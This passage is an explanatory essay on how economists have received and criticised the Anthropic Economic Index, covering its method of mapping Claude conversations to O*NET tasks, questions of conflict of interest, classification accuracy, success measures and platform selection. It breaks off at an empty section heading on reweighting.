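# How economists have received and criticised the Anthropic Economic Index

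## What the Index measures, and what it means that Anthropic publishes it

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and public datasets about how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot and AI model. The company started the series in February 2025. Each release takes a sample of conversations with Claude and sorts them by the kind of work they resemble, using the US government's list of occupations and their tasks. Readers can look up, for example, how many of the conversations resemble programming or a travel agent's work.

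Several economists welcomed the Index because they had many predictions about which jobs AI would affect but little data on what people were doing with it. They also worried that a conversation with Claude may have nothing to do with anyone's job, that Claude's users may be unrepresentative of the workforce, and that the Index may not use the labels "automation" and "augmentation" as economists do. Another concern was that Anthropic earns money from the conversations it counts.

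### From a conversation to an occupation

The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), sets out the method. The team matched private Claude.ai conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and breaks them into nearly 20,000 tasks. To count the conversations without exposing them, the team used Clio, an Anthropic system in which Claude answers set questions about each conversation and researchers see only the totals.

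A small version of Claude first checks whether each conversation might involve an occupational task, and the team discards those it labels "no". Because the full list of O*NET tasks does not fit into a prompt, the team had Claude organise it into a tree, with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and the tasks at the bottom. For each remaining conversation, Claude works down the tree, choosing the best match at each level until it reaches a single task. It sometimes chooses the wrong one. Letting it choose up to three tasks made little difference to the results. The team also discards tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five separate accounts, partly for privacy and partly to reduce noise.

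Tasks then add up to occupations. One task can belong to several occupations, and in that case Handa and colleagues split its conversations equally among them. If $n_t$ conversations end at task $t$, and $k_t$ occupations share that task, then occupation $o$ receives

$$C_o = \sum_{t \in o} \frac{n_t}{k_t}$$

conversations, and its conversation share is $C_o$ divided by the total for all occupations. So if 300 conversations end at a task that three occupations share, each occupation gets 100 of them. The number of people who work in an occupation does not enter the formula, and neither does the time they spend or the value of what they produce.

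Accounts of the sample size differ between one and four million conversations, and both figures come from the first report. The results on tasks and occupations are based on one million conversations from users of Claude.ai's free and Pro versions, all from the week of 16 to 23 December 2024. The "over four million" in the abstract covers every analysis in the paper. An appendix lists five analyses, four with a million conversations each and one with half a million. Three of the five used the same December week, so the total may count some conversations more than once. In Axios' launch article, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic said his team started with the million and filtered it down to conversations about work. If so, the occupation shares are based on somewhat fewer than a million.

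The headline result was that 37.2% of conversations fell under computer and mathematical occupations. This is a share of what people bring to Claude, which many programmers use. It does not mean that 37% of programmers use Claude, or that Claude does 37% of the programming. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came second with 10.3%, mainly writing and editing. Handa and colleagues also found that about 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, and only about 4% in three quarters or more.

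The first report left out business customers. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) included many of them that September by adding API data, meaning requests that customers' own software sends to Claude. It also broke the consumer data down by country and US state. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) added Claude's own estimates of how complex each task is, how much skill it takes, how much Claude decides alone, whether the task succeeds, and whether it is for work, study or private life. By then the share of consumer conversations about computer and mathematical tasks had risen to about 40% and fallen back to 34%; in the API data it was 46%. In the June 2026 release Anthropic (2026) replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling, began to classify what each conversation produces, and linked the usage of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. Anthropic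 warned that these respondents do not represent the general population.

### Exposure scores and the demand for usage data

Before the Index, economists who wanted to know which jobs AI might change relied mostly on exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. These scores don't forecast job loss, because handing a task to AI may cost too much, the law may require a person to do it, or AI may just make the worker faster. Frey and Osborne built an early score in 2017 by training a classifier on 70 labelled occupations. Webb compared the wording of patents with that of job descriptions. The usual reference for language models is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock rated O*NET tasks one by one, partly with the help of language models. They estimated that 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

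All of these exposure scores are judgements about what AI can do. Surveys measured actual use, but in little detail. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in August 2024 that 39% of working-age US adults had used generative AI, but researchers can't ask a survey respondent about 20,000 tasks. Usage logs provide that detail and, unlike exposure scores, record behaviour.

The forecasts and the usage data agree on programming and writing but disagree elsewhere. Handa and colleagues found less use in health care and more in science than Eloundou's team had predicted. Webb had expected exposure to be highest around the 90th percentile of wages, but Claude use was highest in well-paid office and software jobs and lower among the very best paid, such as physicians. Handa and colleagues also concluded that adoption was running behind the forecast, but they were comparing a share of workers (the 80% from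 *GPTs are GPTs*) with a share of occupations (the 57% they found using AI for at least a tenth of their tasks). Because many occupations are tiny, the gap between the two numbers has no clear meaning.

In *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors, the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell liked the idea of comparing what AI could do in a job with what people use it for. Fradkin proposed measuring the gap, and Benzell named it the "Fradkin Wedge" and suggested that it would show how much legal and administrative friction a field has. Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built a similar measure, observed exposure, in March 2026. It starts from the tasks that a language model could do and identifies which of them people already have Claude do. According to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*,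 computer programmers ranked among the most exposed, with 75% of their tasks covered, while roughly 30% of occupations, including cooks and lifeguards, fell below the threshold for any exposure.

Fradkin and Benzell had many criticisms of the first report but still thought it worth having. When Benzell remarked that the work was purely descriptive, Fradkin answered, "This is what our profession under-provides." Academic economists get more credit for identifying causes than for counting things, so this was real praise, but for the type of work; both men doubted that the counts measured economic activity. Benzell also objected to the name, because an index is normally one number and he could not tell which number Anthropic had in mind. He would have preferred "Anthropic Usage Index". Tyler Cowen was less reserved in *Which economic tasks are performed with AI?* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal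 Revolution, where he called the paper "very impressive" and recommended it without discussing its methods.

### Anthropic's stake in the results

Only an AI company can see directly what its users type, so Anthropic does several jobs at once. It writes the questions that Clio applies to each conversation, draws up the categories and decides which tables to release, while also selling Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in public about the economic disruption that AI may cause, and he is listed as an author on the first report. When Anthropic (2025) announced that report, it promised "the clearest picture yet" of AI in real-world work, wording more typical of a company launch than of a statistical office.

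McCrory, now Anthropic's chief economist, speaks fairly openly about the tension. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, he said he wanted to help the company better understand the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its decisions (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026). The moderator, economist Jason Furman, ended by inviting him to return and explain which of Anthropic's forecasts had turned out wrong.

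Published criticism on this point comes mostly from people who are not economists, and it concerns corporate research in general. Tiku (2026) reported several of their views in a Washington Post article, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs, compared AI companies to Exxon, which would not let its staff write whatever they liked about climate change. He said that academics who had moved into the industry had sent him policy papers their employers would not let them publish, but he declined to name the firms. Molly Kinder, formerly a researcher on AI and work at the Brookings Institution, worried that experts who join these companies may no longer speak freely. She also said that Anthropic has openly shared its data on how people use Claude. Few economists, if any, seem to have made this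 criticism of the Index itself in print. Benzell and Fradkin's harsh criticism of the first report was about its measurement and its title.

Economists say they trust research less when it involves a conflict of interest. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised survey of economists and the US public, in which a conflict lowered trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average. An earlier draft (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2024) reported that restricted access to the data also lowers trust substantially. The Index has both problems. But the 28% figure can't be used to correct the Index's findings, because it measures what readers believe and varies a lot with the type of conflict.

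A technical choice by Anthropic's researchers, which few readers would notice, can nearly triple their estimate of AI's effect on productivity. They had calculated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of US labour productivity over a decade. For each task, they divide the time a person would need alone by the time needed with Claude, using Claude's estimates of both. They take the logarithm of this speed-up, weight it by the task's share of wages, and add up the results. In January 2026, with a larger sample, they had to decide how rare a task could be and still count. A minimum of 200 conversations per million gives 1.8 points, while a minimum of 15 gives about 5. Anthropic chose the higher minimum because it reproduced the earlier figure, and explained this in a footnote.

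In the same release, Anthropic adjusted its estimate of 1.8 points to answer two criticisms, though the original figure would have been better advertising than the lower ones that resulted. Critics had objected that Claude is unreliable, so the researchers multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate on it. The estimate fell to 1.2 points for consumer data and 1.0 for API data, roughly as expected if Claude succeeds at two thirds of what people ask on Claude.ai. Critics had also pointed out that jobs have bottlenecks. A teacher who prepares lessons faster, for example, still spends the same hours in the classroom. At the suggestion of the economist Pascual Restrepo, the team let the result depend on how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, where the slow tasks hold back the whole job, and with the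 success rates included, the gain shrinks to 0.8 points for consumer data and 0.6 for API data. At 1.5, where workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6.

The employment results do not support an alarmist view either. Axios reported that Massenkoff and McCrory found no change distinguishable from zero in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to other workers, since the release of ChatGPT. They did find "suggestive evidence" of slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. These results are not strong evidence of independence, because almost any finding serves Anthropic somehow. The company has a commercial reason to show that Claude is useful and harmless, and its chief executive's warnings look better if disruption is coming. A decent productivity gain with no visible unemployment is probably the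 best advertisement it could have. The mixed results are evidence against crude slanting of the numbers, but they cannot rule out subtler choices about what to study and what to leave unpublished.

A better test is how much outsiders can check. Anthropic has published data with its reports since the first one, so an economist can join the task counts to employment statistics and reach a conclusion that Anthropic did not. Handa and colleagues also printed prompts they used, so a researcher with another collection of chats can try the same sorting on it. But the public files hold counts and Anthropic keeps the conversations, so nobody outside can draw a fresh sample or see whether Claude filed a particular chat under the right task. For the September 2025 release, Anthropic had switched to a newer Claude model for the labelling, which put the share of automated use at 49% where the old model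 gave 45% on the same data. Outsiders could not have discovered this difference on their own, and know of it because Appel and colleagues ran the comparison and disclosed it.

Anthropic has also sought outside advice. Handa and colleagues thanked more than a dozen people for comments on early findings and drafts, among them the economists Anders Humlum, Michael Kremer, John List and Robert Seamans. The thanks do not imply that they endorsed the paper, and the acknowledgement does not record what, if anything, they criticised. In 2025 the company set up a council of economists to advise on where to extend the research behind the Index. UVA Darden (2025), the business school of the University of Virginia, announced that its professor Anton Korinek would join, alongside economists with ties to Chicago, MIT Sloan, Wharton and the London School of Economics. The economics team also funds external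 research, according to Anthropic's *Economics* web page.

Korinek's case bears on how independent such advice is. Handa and colleagues thanked him, among others, and a disclaimer in his own paper, *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2025), stated that he served on the advisory board without pay. Tiku reported that by July 2026 he and the growth economist Chad Jones had taken leave from their universities and joined Anthropic. Nothing about this is improper, and Korinek disclosed the tie while he had it. But a reviewer who might later want a job at the company may be less independent than one who never will. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School, who is not an economist, told Tiku that most people on the floor of his old MIT office had some thought of a future at Anthropic.

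OpenAI has faced similar questions. Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, defends publishing quickly, saying it lets policymakers act while there is still time to decide. Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs* and led OpenAI's economic research for a while before leaving in May 2026, had pushed the company to share internal data on how people use ChatGPT. Yet when officials at a summit in India asked her about such data, she had to tell them that a worker's chats give only partial information. Mishkin told Tiku that finding out whether an outsourced worker is about to lose her job to an AI agent requires watching her employer redesign the workflow. Her point applies to Claude's logs as much as to ChatGPT's, and would still apply if a university or a government published them.

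## Whether a conversation with Claude is a work task

It is tempting to read a large conversation share as a sign that AI matters a lot in an occupation. For that to follow, four things have to be true:

1. The conversation is about somebody's work.
2. Claude has assigned it to the right O*NET task.
3. Claude's help succeeded.
4. Tasks that bring in more conversations matter more to the economy.

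Benzell and Fradkin doubted all four when they reviewed the first report on Justified Posteriors in 2025. Fradkin also asked Claude for a harsh referee report on the paper. Its main criticism was that the paper treated a person asking Claude about something as AI performing an economic task. Anthropic has since published new measures that bear on these doubts, and says feedback from outside researchers helped it choose them.

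### The crashing game

Benzell's main example comes from a diagram near the start of the first report. A user writes that a game keeps crashing because the computer has only eight gigabytes of memory. The diagram places this message under the O*NET task of modifying software to improve its performance or adapt it to new hardware, so it adds to the share for computer occupations. Benzell objected that the user is clearly somebody playing a video game, not a programmer. He had the same doubt about the diagram's other example, in which a request to make a blog post follow the Chicago style guide is classified under arts and media.

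Handa and colleagues marked these examples as illustrative, so the gamer may not exist, and the example isn't evidence of how often this happens. But the Index's rules do produce this label. A conversation passes the screening if it "possibly" involves an occupational task, and it is then sorted by the task Claude performs, whatever the user does for a living. Claude is helping to fix software, so the label is correct by the Index's own standard. This kind of task, adapting software to new hardware or improving its performance, was also the most common in the data.

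O*NET has no better category for the gamer. Because it is a list of jobs, it covers hobbies, homework and consumption only where they resemble paid work. A diet plan looks like a dietitian's work, and a holiday itinerary looks like a travel agent's. Homework often falls under teaching. By November 2025, education was the second-largest group on Claude.ai, with 15% of conversations. Anthropic explained that these were mostly help with coursework and review, along with the preparation of teaching materials. The 15% would therefore overstate teachers' use of AI, because it includes many students.

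Benzell calls an activity economic if people make something for their own use, like Robinson Crusoe on his island, or if they take part in a market. The gamer does neither and is, as Benzell put it on Justified Posteriors, "troubleshooting his consumption". Benzell would have dropped "economic" from the paper's title and called it "Which Tasks Are Performed with AI". Fradkin agreed but pointed out that unpaid activity can have economic value. He borrowed an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which people who used to hire someone to repair an appliance can now watch a YouTube video and do it themselves, but GDP does not include the benefit.

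Varian's example also shows why economists shouldn't just exclude private conversations. If people ask Claude for a diet plan instead of paying a dietitian, dietitians may lose business even if none of them uses Claude. That is a different effect from dietitians using AI to work faster, and the conversation share combines the two.

Handa and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They had Claude rate conversations as explicitly work, likely work, possibly work or non-work, and found that only 23% of those that passed the screening were non-work. However, the other 77% includes everything rated "possibly" work. A plainer classification that Anthropic published in January 2026 put Claude.ai at 46% work, 19% coursework and 35% personal. The 46% figure is closer to what an economist wants to know, but it is not directly comparable with the earlier result, because the samples are almost a year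 apart and the later one covers nearly all of a million conversations rather than only those that passed the screening.

Even programming requests are often not for work. The January data reported by Appel and colleagues include a group of 147,984 requests to develop, debug and optimise software. Claude classified 64% of these as work, which leaves about 53,000 for study or private life. In a group of requests about managing personal life, it classified 17% as work.

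Business data are better in this respect. Fradkin had complained that the first report missed much real work because it left out the API, which companies use, and Appel and colleagues added API data in September 2025. Coding and office tasks were more common there than on Claude.ai, and education and writing were less common. Using the new classification in January, Anthropic classed 74% of API requests as work. Claude has less context for classifying these requests, though, because each API record contains only one request and its reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange.

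Claude makes all these judgements about purpose, so outside evidence that supports them is useful. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that the personal share of chats rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Random labels would not show this pattern, but consistently mistaken ones could. If Claude mistook many freelancers' projects for hobbies, the personal share would still rise at weekends, but it would be too high throughout the week. The 46% is therefore approximate, though much better than having no figure. The assumption that a conversation concerns work is wrong for about half of Claude.ai conversations, and economists can now see for which tasks it is wrong most often.

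### Misfiled conversations and the minimum of 15

To find out how often Claude picks the wrong task, Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand. They judged the label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the task tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the bottom, where the individual O*NET tasks are. Benzell thought 150 was a small sample for a paper that draws on four million conversations.

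A random sample of 150 conversations would be large enough to estimate average accuracy fairly well, putting the true figure between about 80% and 91%. The precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A more serious problem is that this sample wasn't random, because the team could read only conversations on which users had submitted feedback. Another is that 150 conversations can cover at most 150 tasks, while the Index reports on thousands, so for most tasks nobody has checked a single conversation.

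Handa and colleagues ran another test that received less attention. They took about 2.8 million conversations, used Clio to group similar ones, and then assigned each group, rather than each conversation, to a task. If the sorting were reliable, both methods should give similar results. For broad occupational groups they did, with a correlation of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. For single occupations the correlation fell as low as 0.70, and for single tasks as low as 0.47. Much of the disagreement arises because O*NET lists many nearly identical tasks, such as two versions of finding out why a computer system has failed. Claude does the sorting in both methods, so comparing them would not reveal a mistake it makes consistently.

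Fradkin was about right to doubt that Claude misclassifies programming conversations very often, but to worry about the minor tasks. Those matter because a task needs only 15 conversations to count as present. "Why 15? Who knows?" Benzell asked on Justified Posteriors. That threshold may be high enough to protect users' privacy but may not be high enough to rule out errors.

A small calculation shows the problem. If the sample has $N$ conversations, Claude misfiles a fraction $e$ of them, and a fraction $s$ of the misfiled ones land on a particular task, then that task receives on average

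$$F = N \cdot e \cdot s$$

conversations that don't belong to it. The following numbers are invented. Say there are a million conversations and Claude is wrong only 1% of the time, which makes 10,000 errors. Nobody has ever asked Claude for help with a certain rare task, but its description resembles that of a common one, so it catches one error in 500. It then receives 20 conversations and passes the minimum, although its real use is zero and Claude is right 99% of the time.

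At the 14% error rate found in the hand check, a million conversations would contain 140,000 errors. If these were spread evenly over O*NET's 19,530 tasks, each task would get about seven, and only a little more than twice that many would lift a task to the minimum. The errors can't be spread that widely, because only a little over 3,000 tasks appeared on Claude.ai in November 2025. They are probably concentrated in programming and writing, where most of the conversations are. Errors can also push a task with a few real conversations below the minimum.

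Misclassified conversations have little effect on the large conversation shares, since 20 conversations in a million are 0.002%. They matter more for claims about how widely AI has spread, such as the finding that 36% of occupations use it for at least a quarter of their tasks. In that calculation, a task with 15 conversations counts as much as one with 15,000. If an occupation has 20 tasks, a single task counted by mistake can raise its total from four to five, which is enough to reach the 25% threshold. Anthropic later raised the 36% figure to 49% by combining its reports, which also gives more chances for tasks to be counted by mistake.

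Fradkin suggested trying minimums of 100 or 1,000 conversations. In January, Anthropic required 100 when it compared tasks, but it kept 15 for the coverage of occupations. Since a similar choice nearly tripled its productivity estimate, the coverage figures should also be reported for a range of minimums. Readers can trust the assignment of conversations to broad occupational groups, but the evidence for assigning them to individual tasks is weak and has improved little since the first report.

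### Whether Claude's help worked

The first report counted a conversation the same way whether or not Claude solved the user's problem. Benzell pointed out that if enough people tried AI for a task and gave up because it didn't work, the task could still reach the minimum to count as one that people use AI for. Fradkin asked on Justified Posteriors, "Where's the indicator of success?" Handa and colleagues conceded that they could not see what happened after the chat, such as whether a user ran the code or checked the facts.

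Anthropic added a measure of success in January 2026. Claude reads each exchange and judges whether Claude completed the task. It judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API requests successful. On Claude.ai, the rate was 61% for software requests and 78% for personal life management. Anthropic suggests that chat users succeed more often because they can clarify what they want and correct mistakes as they go.

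To test the measure, a researcher rated a small set of Claude.ai conversations on which users had given feedback, and the team compared these ratings with Claude's. For API requests, the team used internal and synthetic data. Claude's ratings matched the human ones better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked an elaborate one. Anthropic calls its new measures "directionally accurate", meaning that a higher score should indicate more success, but the 67% figure could be inaccurate.

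Having Claude grade its own work is a problem because if it invents a court case out of ignorance, it may not recognise the mistake when it grades the answer. A human grader with only the transcript would have some of the same trouble, because the transcript ends before the lawyer files the brief or the programmer runs the code.

Some evidence suggests that the scores are informative. In the API data, success falls from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on those that would take five hours or more, reaching 50% at 3.5 hours. METR, a research group that gives models a fixed set of software tasks, puts the 50% point at two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about five for Opus 4.5. The resemblance is encouraging, but Claude also estimated how long the tasks would take, and METR chooses its tasks, whereas Claude's users choose their own and may avoid those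 they expect it to fail at. The 67% success rate therefore applies only to the tasks people bring to Claude, and is probably higher than it would be for all the tasks in their jobs. It also describes the models of November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

There is now some evidence on whether conversations succeed, where before there was none. It is good enough to compare kinds of task, but not to measure how much usable work the conversations produced.

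### Frequency and value

Fradkin said that asking Claude to help him interpret medical results had probably been worth more to him than things he uses it for more often, such as checking his referee reports. The Index counts each of those conversations once. He added that as AI gets cheaper, people will use it for more trivial things, so the counts can rise faster than the value. Handa and colleagues had checked whether programmers might dominate the data because they open many short chats. They found nearly the same pattern when they counted accounts instead of conversations, but counting accounts doesn't measure what the conversations were worth either.

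Conversation counts can also understate how much people rely on Claude for rare tasks. The number of conversations about a task is the number of times it comes up multiplied by the share of those times that people ask Claude. In another invented example, a landlord repairs a boiler twice a year and asks Claude both times. She also writes 1,000 emails a year and asks for help with 5% of them. That makes two conversations about boilers and 50 about emails, although she uses AI for every repair and hardly ever for emails. Fradkin raised this point when Benzell wondered why repairing ranked so low among the skills in the first report. The low ranking may also have a simpler explanation. The prompt was to identify the skills Claude showed, and explaining how to mend a washing machine could just as well count as "instructing" or "troubleshooting".

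Benzell was most surprised by how little managerial work appeared in the data. In its June 2026 survey, Anthropic found that managers made up 23% of the Claude users who responded, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. The respondents are not representative, but the gap suggests that managers do use Claude, mostly for things other than managing. A low share of sessions for an occupation's tasks is therefore poor evidence that people in that occupation don't use AI.

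Anthropic has tried several ways to measure value more closely. In January it introduced "effective AI coverage", the share of a worker's day that Claude could handle successfully. For each occupation, Anthropic takes the tasks that appear in the Claude.ai data, weights each by its share of working time and Claude's success rate, and adds up the results. Data entry workers score high even though only two of their nine tasks appear, because one of them, reading and entering data, fills most of their day. Microbiologists score lower than their task list would suggest because, although half of their tasks appear, laboratory work takes more of their time.

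This is an improvement, because a task no longer gains weight just by being popular. It still uses the minimum of 15 to decide which tasks appear, and it still relies on Claude's estimates of time and success. It also assumes that a conversation resembling a task could replace the task. Anthropic itself gives the example of a conversation matched to a teacher giving a lecture, where it is unclear how the chat would shorten the lecture.

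The June report measured computing costs in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Work conversations that match better-paid occupations generally use more tokens. Those about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Token counts do show how unequal conversations are, since one that builds an app typically uses at least 15 times as many tokens as one that produces an explanation. However, they measure computing costs, and an answer that uses many tokens can still be worthless.

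Fradkin wanted to know what people would be willing to pay. The API data come closest to measuring this, since they show what customers' requests cost. Appel and colleagues found that the most common API tasks tend to cost more than the rarer ones, which is modest evidence that frequency and value go together in business use. But the price is only a rough guide to what a customer expects to gain, and many chats on Claude.ai cost the user nothing extra.

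Anthropic's later study of scientists, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), shows how much a task's share of conversations can differ from its importance within a single profession. It analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of them, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. Yet the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results. Of the four assumptions, the one that more conversations mean more economic importance still has the least support.

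## Whether Claude's users can stand for the workforce

Even a work conversation that Claude files under the right task comes from someone who chose Claude, and most people who use AI at work don't use Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI*, cite a US survey from late 2024 in which 73% of people who used AI at work used ChatGPT and 12% used Claude. If Claude attracts people who do unusual work, the Index will misrepresent how everyone else uses AI, a problem Yin and Ogut call platform selection.

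### Programming on ChatGPT and on Claude

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies of how people use their chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, against 36% for Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), also found that more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work.

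The two numbers measure different things. OpenAI's researchers sorted messages by topic, while Anthropic sorts conversations by O*NET task. Anthropic's computer and mathematical group includes things few people would call programming, such as help with the gamer's crashing computer. The ChatGPT study also covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, so it misses programmers who use a company account.

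A rough calculation suggests that the gap is nonetheless real. Work accounts for a little under 30% of ChatGPT messages, so even if every programming message were for work, programming would make up about 15% of work messages. That is less than half of Claude's 36%, which includes private conversations.

According to Yin and Ogut, computer and mathematical tasks fell from about 40% of Claude.ai conversations to 32% in the year to February 2026. That brings Claude.ai somewhat closer to ChatGPT's mix of tasks, but in the API data the share was 52%. These figures also don't cover what ChatGPT's users were doing by then, so it would be premature to call this convergence.

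### Conversations compared with jobs

Michelle Yin of Northwestern University and Burhan Ogut of the American Institutes for Research make the fullest statistical criticism of using such data to study jobs. They start with a simple ratio. For occupation $o$,

$$\psi_o = \frac{\text{share of conversations}}{\text{share of employment}}$$

A ratio of 1 means an occupation is as common in the conversations as in the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of Claude.ai conversations and 3.4% of US employment, a ratio of about 9.4. Food preparation and serving accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, a ratio of about 0.08. Office and administrative work is slightly underrepresented on Claude.ai, with 9.4% of conversations and 11.8% of employment in Yin and Ogut's table, although they describe it as overrepresented.

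Collecting more conversations from the same users would not make the sample representative of the workforce. A pollster who interviewed people only at a software conference would misjudge the country's mix of jobs no matter how many people they interviewed. More data from the same users would bring the estimate for food preparation closer to 0.7%, not to its 8.8% share of the workforce.

But the ratio partly reflects real differences in AI use. Even a complete record of the country's AI conversations would contain a larger share of programming than the workforce does, because programmers use AI more. In the 2024 survey, 55% of computer and mathematical workers had used AI at work, against 10% in food preparation, a difference of between five and six times. The two ratios differ by a factor of more than 100, so most of that difference must come from other factors, such as how often each user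 opens a chat or which chatbot they prefer.

The ratio also doesn't show who the users are, despite the title *Who Uses AI*. The Index classifies usage by task, so a biologist who asks for help with a script counts towards programming. Yin and Ogut often write as if they had observed the users' jobs, but they observed only what the users asked for.

### How observed exposure works

Most of their criticism concerns observed exposure, the score that Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built from Index data of August and November 2025. A task counts as covered if it passes two tests. The ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* must show that a language model could at least double the speed of the work, alone or with extra software, and Claude must be seen doing the task often enough for work. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, give the minimum as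 100 observations. The score for an occupation is then

$$R_o = \sum_{t \in o} w_t \, c_t \, a_t$$

where $w_t$ is the share of working time that task $t$ takes, as estimated by Claude, and $c_t$ is 1 if the task is covered and 0 if not. The factor $a_t$ runs from 0.5, when people work on the task together with Claude, to 1, when they hand it over completely. Imagine a clerk who spends half her time on a task that Claude does alone, a fifth on one that people do with Claude, and the rest on tasks that aren't covered. Her occupation scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 60%.

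The scores are far below what is possible according to the ratings. Claude covers 33% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, though language models could in theory speed up 94% of it. For example, the ratings class authorising pharmacy refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it.

The finding of no clear rise in unemployment comes from comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose occupations score zero for exposure. This comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of these job starts three days after publication because the labels for the two groups had been swapped.

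Platform selection could affect the unemployment result, because a score of zero means only that the occupation's tasks were rare on Claude. In the 2024 survey, 17% of transport workers and 35% of construction workers said they had used AI at work. If many workers in zero-score occupations use other chatbots, comparing them with workers in higher-scoring occupations will understate AI's effect.

Massenkoff and McCrory tried other thresholds and weights and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This is reassuring about the formula, but every version used data from Claude, so the checks don't rule out bias from who chooses to use Claude.

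### One regression, ten scores

Yin and Ogut examined whether the choice of platform changes what economists conclude about jobs. Using 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, for 2015 to 2024, they compared how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations (a difference-in-differences design). They ran the same regression with ten different versions of the exposure score. Some versions used conversation shares from different Claude releases or from the API, others were variants of observed exposure, and two came from Microsoft's Copilot.

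When Claude.ai data from December 2024 were used to measure exposure to AI, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed had employment 0.12 percentage points lower after 2022. With data from February 2026, the figure was 0.22 points, or 1.9 times as large. Both estimates covered the same people, jobs and years, so the apparent effect of AI grew only because the Claude data were newer.

That is a fair warning to anyone who treats raw conversation shares as a fixed property of an occupation. However, the factor of 1.9 covers only the eight versions that Yin and Ogut had not reweighted to match employment. Across all ten, the factor is 22.4, according to an appendix table. On the other hand, the differences among the ten employment estimates fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the differences for wages and labour force participation meet it.

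They attribute the estimate's growth to changes in who uses Claude, particularly after Claude Code, a programming tool, launched in 2025. In their main text, the computer and mathematical share rises from 28% in December 2024 to 36% in August 2025. In their appendix, it starts at 37%, which matches the first Index report, and rises only to 39%. If the appendix is right, the launch changed this share much less than their explanation requires.

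The employment estimates are fragile. For observed exposure as published, the estimate is −0.139 percentage points, but it shrinks to −0.003 when Yin and Ogut leave out 2020 and 2021. A likely reason is that the pandemic hit in-person jobs hardest, so office jobs looked unusually good in those years and seemed to lose ground afterwards.

A difference-in-differences estimate also requires that both groups of occupations were on similar paths beforehand. All seven versions tested meet this condition according to the main text, but six of them fail it according to the appendix. When Yin and Ogut calculated the uncertainty by broad occupational group, none of nine estimates was statistically significant. They argue that the regression is only a diagnostic, and that a stable score should give stable answers even in a flawed regression. This is a reasonable defence of the diagnostic, but it means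 the estimates are not evidence of how AI affected employment.

### Consumer data against API data

Yin and Ogut put consumer and API data separately into a rebuilt version of observed exposure and got employment estimates with opposite signs. The table gives these estimates in percentage points of employment per standard deviation of exposure.

| Claude data from | Consumer, all years | API, all years | Consumer, without 2020–21 | API, without 2020–21 |
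|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 | +0.015 | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.041 | +0.048 | −0.047 |
| February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.055 | +0.069 | +0.025 |

None of the API estimates is statistically significant. Without the pandemic years, no estimate in the table is significant, and the signs swap in two of the three releases. When Yin and Ogut use plain conversation shares instead of the rebuilt score, consumer and API data both give negative estimates. So the change of sign depends on how they build the score and which years they include.

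They argue that only the users can explain the difference, because both kinds of data come from the same company, models and classifier. But the classifier has less context in the API data, and people use the two products differently. When a shop's software has Claude answer a complaint, the request counts as customer service work even though no customer service worker was involved. The regressions also cover different workers, because the two kinds of data cover different occupations. For February 2026, the consumer regression uses 5.8 million records and the API regression uses 4.5 million.

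### What reweighting does

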